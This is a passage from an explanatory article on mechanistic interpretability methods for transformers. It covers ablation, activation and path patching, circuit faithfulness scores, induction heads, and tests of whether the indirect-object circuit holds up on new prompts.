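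Flattening a pattern can make an idle head active. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a value of zero and divides the remaining 0.1 among nine tokens that each have a value of 1. The head normally writes 0.1, but with equal weights on all ten tokens it writes 0.9. Since the head was contributing almost nothing before, any damage would come from what flattening added.

The simplest check is to repeat the ablation with different replacements. Khan and colleagues ablated the ten heads that most affected Laya's preference for names. The rate at which the model followed a misplaced name fell from 75.0% to 66.9% when they replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and to 65.0% when they used zeros. Results this close make it unlikely that the choice of replacement produced the effect.

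Huang ablated heads only by setting their outputs to zero, and acknowledges that part of the measured effect could come from the unusual activations this creates. The controls partly address this concern, because zeroing random heads did little damage on average. But zero is further from normal for a head with large outputs, and neither control matched the heads on output size. Control heads with outputs typically as large as those of the chosen five would help to separate the effect of losing what the heads contribute from the effect of the unusual activations.

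Ablating heads can also damage performance on ordinary inputs. When Khan and colleagues averaged the outputs of the 80 top-ranked heads, the model followed misplaced names in only 29.4% of cases, but its accuracy on the original options fell from 90.3% to 41.9%. Averaging the outputs of 80 random heads left accuracy at 85.2%, so the number of altered heads doesn't explain the drop. The top-ranked heads evidently have other functions that the model needs, so the fall to 29.4% doesn't isolate their contribution to reading names.

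## From a causal effect to a mechanism

Suppose the ablation result for head 5.3 passes every check, so researchers know that the head matters for these sentences. To claim that it finds the subject and copies its grammatical number, they still have to explain the head's attention pattern (the query-key side), identify what it copies (the value-output side) and trace which later components use the result.

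They also need a test that the claim could fail. For example, they could run the model on "The dogs often" but insert the head's output from "The cats often". If the head copies only number, little should change, because both subjects are plural. If "meow" becomes more likely, the head copies more than number. Ablating the head would not distinguish these two possibilities, because it removes the number information in either case.

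### Patching on one pair of prompts

This way of swapping an internal value between inputs is called activation patching. It works best with two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the information of interest, such as "The dogs often" and "The dog often". For these prompts, the measure could be the logit of "bark" minus the logit of "barks", which might be 2.5 for the plural prompt and −1.5 for the singular one.

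1. Run the model on "The dog often" and save head 5.3's output at "often".
2. Run the model on "The dogs often", but replace the head's output at "often" with the saved one. Let all later components respond.
3. Measure the logit difference again.

If the swap lowers the difference from 2.5 to 0.5, the 2-point drop is half of the 4-point gap between the prompts. Changing this one output therefore has half the effect of changing the subject itself.

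Patching in the other direction, from the plural prompt into the singular one, can give a different result. Suppose two heads both carry the plural marking and either is enough to produce "bark". Replacing one head's output in the plural run with its singular output doesn't change the verb, because the other head is still enough. Patching only from singular to plural would therefore miss both heads, whereas inserting either head's plural output into the singular run does change the verb.

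Activation patching shows that the head's output matters but not where it goes next. Path patching tests one route at a time. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference as whether the mediator is a component or a whole path. The following steps test whether head 5.3 acts by supplying information that a later head, 7.1, copies.

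1. Run both prompts and save every component's output.
2. Run "The dogs often" with head 5.3's output from "The dog often", but hold every other component before head 7.1 at its saved plural output. Record the values that head 7.1 computes.
3. Run "The dogs often" once more, changing only head 7.1's values to the recorded ones. Let all later components respond.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

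Suppose it falls by 1.6, compared with 2 when the swap could act through every path. Suppose also that the same procedure gives 0 for head 7.1's queries and 0.3 for the direct path to the output. Then most of head 5.3's effect comes from information that head 7.1 copies. If the 1.6 had come through the queries or keys, head 5.3 would have influenced where head 7.1 attends. The effects of separate paths may not add up to the total, because later components can respond to combinations of changes.

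### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have traced enough of these connections, they can propose a circuit and ask whether it is sufficient for the task. They run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated and calculate the circuit faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is a performance measure, such as the average logit difference. *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with all the components under study ablated. If the average logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 2.6 for the circuit and 0.2 for the ablated model, the score is (2.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or about 0.86.

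A score can exceed 1, since the ablated components may include some that normally work against the right answer. The score can also hide failures. If the full model gives a difference of 3 on every sentence, and the circuit gives 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, both average 3 and the score is a perfect 1. The results for each sentence are therefore worth reporting along with the average.

A large circuit may score well just because it contains most of the model, so its score should be compared with those of random circuits. Hsu and colleagues report that the circuits from their search method were 80% more faithful than random circuits containing up to 60% of the model. They also tested how well the method recovered the attention heads in circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, which assumes that those circuits are correct. The average AUROC on this test was 0.97.

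Even a perfect score shows only that the circuit can produce the answer when the rest of the model is ablated, but the intact model may produce it another way.

### Induction heads

The induction head, which continues repeated sequences, is the best-studied head with a known mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. After "A B … A", for example, it attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. With random tokens, a head can't pass just by attending to words that usually come next.

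A single head can't do this. It has to pick out B because of the token *before* B, but its score for a position depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved. So an earlier head first attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward. The following example shows what then happens at the last position of "A B C A", with an invented score of 4 for a match.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
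|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Information from the earlier head | none | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" |
| Score with the query "A" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.017 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The induction head's keys use information from the earlier head, and its query uses the current token, so the query matches the key at position 2. Its values carry the token at each position, so the head copies B from position 2.

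This account has passed several tests it could have failed. It implies that ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues found none in them. In the small attention-only models they had analysed (transformers without feed-forward layers), the weights of every induction head had the structure the account requires. The keys matched information from an earlier head against the current token, and the value and output matrices raised the logits of the tokens they copied.

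In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a stricter test he ran on two-layer attention-only models. He replaced the heads' attention patterns with the ones the account predicts. Ablating a head raises the model's loss (its average prediction error), and he measured how much of that increase the idealised pattern recovered. For the earlier head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The idealised pattern therefore explains nearly all of the earlier head's effect, but even the fuller pattern leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

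The same behaviour can also come from another mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 contains induction heads that use positions: an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next token. On "A B C A", both mechanisms would give the same attention map for the induction head and the same prediction. Path patching could tell them apart, because the position-based mechanism sends information through the induction head's queries and the other sends it through the keys.

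#### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Other researchers often use the term for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, a narrower ability.

In the models the researchers tracked, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning rose in the same period, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change. But the models could have acquired a more general ability, such as combining heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The researchers also had only about 15 saved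 copies for the large models, so they could not tell precisely whether the two changes coincided.

To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of its own token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a number the model learns for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for an induction head, because the key at B can already contain A. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This supports the proposal that induction heads are sufficient for the jump, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large models.

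The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models. In those without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, and ablating most other heads increased it. Because the remaining heads' attention patterns were kept fixed during these ablations, an earlier head that acts only by helping an induction head find its target would look unimportant, even though the mechanism depends on it. The results were less consistent in models with feed-forward layers. In one six-layer model, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from ablating the others.

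These are the grades Olsson and colleagues gave each line of their own evidence for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
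| Weight analysis | Weak | None | None |
| Overall | Strong | Medium | Medium |

The overall grades for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute *something*, are strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large models.

The overall "medium" rating for large models rests mainly on timing, which the researchers call correlational. They add examples from a model with 13 billion parameters, in which some heads that pass the random-token test also do matching that is less literal. When the text followed patterns such as "month, animal", one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. With four equally likely categories, attention spread evenly over earlier lines would have put about a quarter there. Such examples make a broader role plausible but don't measure its share of the total.

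#### What later work changed

Later research supports the mechanism better than the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head and explained mathematically how training produces it. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the head's emergence.

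*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translating into French. It concludes from ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. Few heads belonged to both groups, although heads in each group scored fairly high on the other group's measure. The ablation results revise the broad claim about induction heads for few-shot learning (learning from a few examples). They conflict less directly with Olsson and colleagues' results, which are based on loss over ordinary text, where names and phrases often repeat and induction heads can help predict them.

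Finding induction heads in a large model therefore doesn't show that its in-context learning depends on them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets out a suitable test. It removes the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and compares the effect on in-context learning with that of removing the same number of random heads from each layer.

### Does the pattern's arrival explain the ability?

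Evidence from training is more convincing if researchers can intervene on what changed. Baherwani and colleagues did this by inserting attention patterns from a later checkpoint, or saved copy, of a Pythia model into an earlier one. They used five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. Each training run had 154 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. For each prompt, they found the first checkpoint at which the right token became the most probable one, and used that checkpoint and the one before it.

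They tested four abilities, each on a single prompt: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name for the recipient of a gift. The abilities appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to repeat the string, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average.

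Putting the later patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement, and using fewer heads recovered less. So for these prompts, the patterns help cause the ability. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once the attention weights delivered it, but it mostly lacked a way to find that information. Within a single head, the value-output side was ready before the query-key side.

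The experiment doesn't show why the patterns changed. An induction head's pattern depends on what an earlier head writes into its keys, so a new pattern in one head may result from learning in another. Inserting the finished pattern bypasses the earlier head's contribution. The insertion also doesn't show that the later model needs these patterns. A researcher could test that by putting the earlier patterns into the later checkpoint and checking whether the ability disappears. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads on the same prompt they used to show the recovery, so some of the improvement may reflect that selection.

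They found further support in a synthetic task with a known correct pattern. A model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on a fixed subset of the first 16. When each output depended on eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. Adding a constant to the attention scores at the correct positions let it learn the task in under 1,000 steps. This intervention on training shows that finding the pattern was the main obstacle.

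However, the positions that mattered in this task never changed, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns with changing positions may behave differently, and that their Pythia results cover only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In other synthetic experiments, they found that longer contexts delay learning. Muşat and colleagues found a similar delay for induction heads. In their minimal setting, the time these heads took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

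### More than one circuit for the same task

Calling a circuit *the* mechanism for a task implies that no very different circuit would do as well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives in GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

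The researchers treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between components and gave each connection a switch. They then searched for a way to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the answers right and ensuring that the discarded connections could not do the task by themselves. To find a second circuit, they added a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

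| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of everything outside it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%, though Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate. In 20 searches on the names task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

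They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, many different selections of connections will add up to nearly the same total. For example, there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 connections from 20. If the outputs fall into only 1,000 distinguishable groups, at least one group must contain 16 or more selections. The proof leaves out normalisation layers and assumes that the additive approximation is accurate for the prompts used. The number of distinguishable groups grows very quickly with the number of prompts, so two circuits that agree on a small test set may disagree on a larger one.

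Chen and colleagues think that each circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out the task, and that these alternatives are active in the intact model, unlike backups, which respond only to damage. They do not conclude that circuit research is worthless.

#### How a defender of circuits could reply

Low overlap could mean that the circuits contain a few necessary connections and many unnecessary ones. Chen and colleagues' results give some support to this. They kept only the connections common to more and more of their circuits, and 11 connections alone still gave over 90% accuracy. The comparison of A with B also gives some support. The connections outside A include 1,193 of B's 1,289, yet together they do no better than guessing. Either the 96 connections that A and B share are vital, or the roughly 30,000 extra ones interfere with B. If they interfere, B's success in isolation is weak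 evidence of what it does inside the full model.

Chen and colleagues cut the 11 connections to three and still got 86.7% accuracy. The three form a chain from the input, through the first feed-forward layer and the values of one late attention head, to the output. Nothing in this circuit feeds the head's queries or keys, so all its scores are equal and its attention is uniform. Earlier research on this task had found that this head suppresses the names it attends to. The circuit can probably still choose the right name because the wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head suppresses the wrong name more. In the intact model, the head has informative queries and keys and attends selectively, so the circuit gets the answer by a method that the model does not normally use.

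Chen and colleagues argue that even this small core is dispensable. Removing any one of its connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is surprising because removing one should already break a single chain. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using the three connections, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they divided the task by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. But within each order, the right answer is always in the same position, first or second, so a circuit could pass by choosing that position without identifying who receives the gift.

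The choice of ablation and performance measure also affects the overlap. The main experiments set everything outside the circuit to zero and passed any circuit that ranked the right name above the wrong one, by any margin. Across repeated runs, circuits found by ACDC, an older search method, shared 4% of their connections when it replaced activations with zeros and 29% when it replaced them with activations from other prompts. With a third method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when the search rewarded only the right name and 34% when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues object that the stricter goal keeps connections unrelated to the task. That goal is still more relevant for someone who wants to know how the model produced its output, although an overlap of 34% is far from identifying a single circuit.

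Another possible reply, that the two circuits are the same parts with different wiring, is weaker. They share 64.2% of their components, but random sets of the same sizes would share about 54%, because circuit A contains 67.7% of all components and circuit B contains 73.0%.

The search procedure also needs a control. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting weights alone can turn a large enough random network into an approximation of almost any chosen transformer. A search over tens of thousands of switches might similarly build a method for the task instead of finding the one the model uses. Running the same search on a model with shuffled weights, or on a task the model can't do, would show how often this happens. Comparing the discovered circuit with random circuits of the same size doesn't test for this, because the random circuits weren't optimised for the task.

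More precise causal tests can also separate circuits with equal scores. If circuit A is supposed to carry the repeated name through a certain head, patching in that head's output from a prompt with a different repeated name should change the answer in a predictable way. Researchers can do this while the rest of the model runs normally, so it tests what the whole model does rather than what an isolated part could do. Two circuits might both pass, in which case the model may use both. That result would be consistent with a head doing a particular job, but not with it being the only head that does.

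### Patching part of a vector

Many of these tests swap only one direction within a vector, since a component may carry several kinds of information. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this can mislead. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later component uses it. The second would affect the verb if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. Neither entry therefore normally affects whether the model outputs a singular or plural verb.

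Now suppose we run the model on a singular sentence, whose vector is (−1, 0), and patch in only the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a plural sentence, whose vector is (1, 0). The two vectors differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched vector is (0, 1). The verb changes because raising the second entry from 0 to 1 activates a dormant pathway, one that can affect the output but normally plays no part. This makes it look as though the diagonal direction carries grammatical number when it doesn't.

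Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The two groups disagree about how often the problem arises, but a researcher can check for it in a particular case by also patching the whole vector. In the example, that gives (1, 0) and leaves the verb unchanged. If a partial patch has a much larger effect than the full one, it has probably produced a combination of values that the model never uses.

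## Testing a mechanism on inputs it was not found on

Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism on the same kind of prompt they found it on, so it can pass every test and still not describe how the model handles sentences with a different structure. They have examined this problem closely for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, because they understood that circuit well enough to predict which prompts should make it fail.

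### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model has to finish a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" (the indirect object), not "John" (the subject). The paper proposes that the circuit does this in three steps.

1. Find all the names in the prompt.
2. Discard every name that appears more than once.
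3. Output the name that is left.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later tested the circuit on new prompts. They summarise its main groups of heads as follows.

| Heads | Position they update | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | That "John" came just before |
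| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | That the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | The same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | The last word, "to" | The second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name-mover | The last word, "to" | "Mary" | The name itself, which becomes the answer |

The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries in a way that lowers the scores of both mentions of "John", so most of the name movers' attention falls on "Mary". The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that back up the name movers and some that counteract them. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference between the two names.

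### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The algorithm works only if the wrong name is repeated and the right name is not. Nainani and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that repeat both names. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names appear twice and step 2 discards both. Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. If the circuit suppresses whichever name appears most often, it should answer "John".

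They tested the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives the average logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name, with the equivalent probability in brackets.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 (97%) | 3.119 (96%) | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 (89%) | 2.722 (94%) | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 (77%) | 3.174 (96%) | 2.586 |

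A logit difference of $d$ means that the odds of the right name against the wrong one are $e^d$ to 1. Nainani and colleagues also give the model's DoubleIO difference as 2.138, which makes the odds $e^{2.138}$, or 8.48 to 1. "Mary" therefore receives 8.48/9.48, or about 89%, of the probability that the model assigns to the two names. The value of 2.118 gives the same rounded percentage.

This percentage is for a prompt with the average logit difference, and the share of prompts the model gets right can be quite different. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 500 prompts of almost the same form as DoubleIO. The model got 68.4% right, compared with about 99% of ordinary prompts.

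The extra sentence makes the task harder, but GPT-2 still ranks the right name higher where the algorithm gives no answer or the wrong one. Discarding repeated names therefore can't be GPT-2's whole method. It may still be a fair description of what GPT-2 does on the original prompts, where only one name repeats and several methods would give the same answer.

The last column gives the circuit's faithfulness score. It leaves out the usual subtraction of the ablated baseline, but 1 still means that the circuit matches the model. A circuit that scores 2.586 does the task very well but describes the model badly, because it leaves out whatever makes these prompts difficult for GPT-2.

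#### Why the circuit beat the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the high scores to the ablation. To test the circuit, they replaced the signal on every connection outside it with an average from other prompts. In the original prompts, only the name "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads and leaves out those from other words. On a DoubleIO prompt, the second "Mary" should activate the same heads, but the ablation has replaced its signal to them with the average. The isolated circuit therefore detects only the repeat of "John" and suppresses that name, which is always the wrong answer.

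They call this S2 hacking, after their label for the subject's second mention. In effect, the ablation tells the circuit which name to avoid.

The attention patterns fit this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (GPT-2's layers and heads are numbered from zero) divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head gives "John" more than twice as much weight as "Mary". The imbalance begins in duplicate-token head 3.0 and continues through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why it still tends to answer correctly.

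#### What survives

The behavior of individual heads carried over to the new prompts better than the algorithm did. When Nainani and colleagues moved the isolated circuit from the original prompts to the new ones, most heads' attention to their usual target changed by less than 0.05. They also repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts and found the same heads. The main difference was that the second "Mary" now also fed into the S-inhibition heads and pushed the answer in the wrong direction.

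They then restored the missing connections from the repeated mentions of "Mary" to the original 110-connection circuit, ten for DoubleIO and twenty for TripleIO. The score fell from 1.29 to 0.77 for DoubleIO and from 2.59 to 0.79 for TripleIO. The new TripleIO score is much closer to 1, but the new DoubleIO score is only slightly closer. The better evidence for the new circuit is that patching the restored connections changes the full model's output.

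All 26 heads appear in both extended circuits. Part of that overlap was guaranteed because the researchers started from the old circuit and added to it, but when they repeated the search across every head in the model, they found no important new ones.

It is still unknown how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes before "John" in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suspect that previous-token head 2.2, which attends much more to whichever name came first, is responsible. They chose it from a short list of causally important heads by looking at attention patterns, so its role in the choice is still a hypothesis. Someone could test this by giving the head the attention weights it would have had with the names in the other order and checking whether the advantage reverses.

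### How much scores vary on the original prompts

A changed score on new prompts is informative only if scores are reasonably stable on the old ones. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found large variation for the indirect-object circuit. The original prompts come from 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores were consistently higher when the subject came first. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

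Even the average score depends on whether one averages before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, a perfect score of 1. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 2, which average 1.375. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

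In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace the most extreme scores mainly to small denominators, which makes the scores less alarming than they look. They measure how far the preference between two answers moves when the prompt changes from one version to another, and divide the circuit's change by the full model's. If the full model's preference moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Across prompts, the relative error tended to be largest where the full model's preference hardly moved, while the absolute error tended to be smallest there. This happened even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause.

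Small denominators explain the outliers well, but they don't show that the circuit fits the more ordinary prompts. For those prompts, a researcher should report both the ratio and the absolute gap between the circuit and the model.

The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues reran the test, varying whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt, whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, and whether they distinguished between token positions. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' stated hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

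Some of this sensitivity arises because the experiments measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they understand completely, because a compiler produced its weights from a program. It calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation, so the connection is part of the circuit only by the second test. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried found it exactly.

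A comparison between old and new prompts therefore needs the same ablation on both. If the replacement values are averages, the prompts used to compute them matter too. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, so using fewer prompts to compute the averages for the new set could by itself make the mechanism appear to fail.

### Transfer between versions of a task

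Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts for one circuit in two ways. Rai and colleagues ran a broader test on 32 versions of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. Each comparison changed a single feature of the prompt, for example by replacing names with letters ("Person X") or by asking about the eighth box instead of the first.

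For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. They then tested it on 200 prompts from another version. If $C_i$ is the circuit from version $i$, and $f(C_i, D_j)$ is its faithfulness on test prompts from version $j$, then the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

This compares the transferred circuit with one found on version $j$ itself, using the same prompts for both, so a version that is hard for every circuit doesn't count as a failure to transfer.

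To decide whether a shortfall was larger than chance, they estimated a noise floor.

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from a version's test set, allowing repeats, and score its own circuit on them.
2. Do the same again with a fresh draw, and record the difference between the two scores.
3. Repeat 2,000 times. The noise floor is the value that 95% of the differences stay below.

The median noise floor was 5.6 points on a scale where 100 means a perfect match. This is compatible with a spread of 50 points between single prompts, because the floor applies to averages over 200 prompts. With one exception, floors ranged from 1.3 points for one version of the addition task to 21.9 for one version of entity binding, so the same allowance for noise would not have suited every task. The exception had a floor of about 122 points because its denominator was close to zero, and the researchers dropped the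 comparison that used it.

A transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors.

| Task | Both directions worked | One direction worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most pairs transferred in only one direction. On Qwen, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. The eighth-box circuit showed no shortfall on first-box questions. In such cases, one mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

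Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. The change from names to letters was one of these pairs in all three models. GPT-2's circuit for names fell 27.0 points short on letters, and its circuit for letters fell 12.7 points short on names, against a floor of 4.0. The evidence is less clear for one entity-binding pair, which failed in its weaker direction by 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

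#### What the transfer test can miss

The test counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that outperforms the model passes. On Qwen, the circuit found on eight-box prompts scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11, and the test counts this as a success. The indirect-object circuit's scores of 1.29 and 2.59 would also have passed, although they were the sign that something was wrong. Measuring each score's distance from 1 in either direction would catch these cases.

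The noise floor also measures only how much a fixed circuit's score varies with the choice of test prompts. It leaves out variation in the circuit itself, which depends on the prompts used to find it. When Rai and colleagues ran the search separately on two halves of one version's data, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). A stricter noise floor would come from comparing the scores of two such circuits on the same test set. Some of the narrow failures might fall within it.

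The median overlap between versions was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. An overlap near 0.5 is weak evidence that two versions use different mechanisms, because repeating the search on a single version gives a similar overlap of 0.58.

#### More varied prompts

Searching for a circuit on a mixture of versions can mislead, because the search can combine separate mechanisms into one circuit without this showing in the faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues demonstrate this with mixtures of two entirely different tasks. On Llama, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its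 connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit.

With a cruder search method, two of nine pairs didn't show this effect. But it happened often enough that a good score on varied prompts doesn't prove there is a single mechanism. For each type of prompt, the score of circuits found on the other types is much more informative.

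Rai and colleagues also tried grouping the prompts before the search by which connections seemed to matter for each prompt. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping mostly separated the two versions, and in four of those pairs the groups' circuits clearly covered different versions. For the other pairs, the grouping did not consistently do better than a random split.

#### Rephrasing the same sentence

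Wu and colleagues found a sharper divide between templates on subject-verb agreement, the task that the invented head 5.3 performs. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The high overlap within groups makes it unlikely that an unstable search caused the difference. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the circuits for an indirect-object task and a number-comparison task also depended on the template.

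They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways. In one case, they patched a circuit to make plural verbs more likely, using connections identified on a different sentence, but singular verbs became more likely instead.

This result need not contradict that of Nainani and colleagues, who found that the model used the same heads on all their prompts. Wu and colleagues compare connections rather than heads, and a head can perform the same function in two sentences while receiving its input through different connections. Their templates may also differ from one another more than a DoubleIO prompt differs from an original one. Little overlap between circuits doesn't prove that they work differently, since Chen and colleagues found circuits with hardly any shared connections for the same prompts. Showing that two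 templates need separate mechanisms would also require running the transfer test on them.

### Two predictions that came true

The examples so far mostly show mechanisms falling short on new inputs. In other cases, researchers drew on what they knew about particular heads to make correct predictions about inputs quite unlike those used to identify the heads.

#### Misleading a model that counts characters

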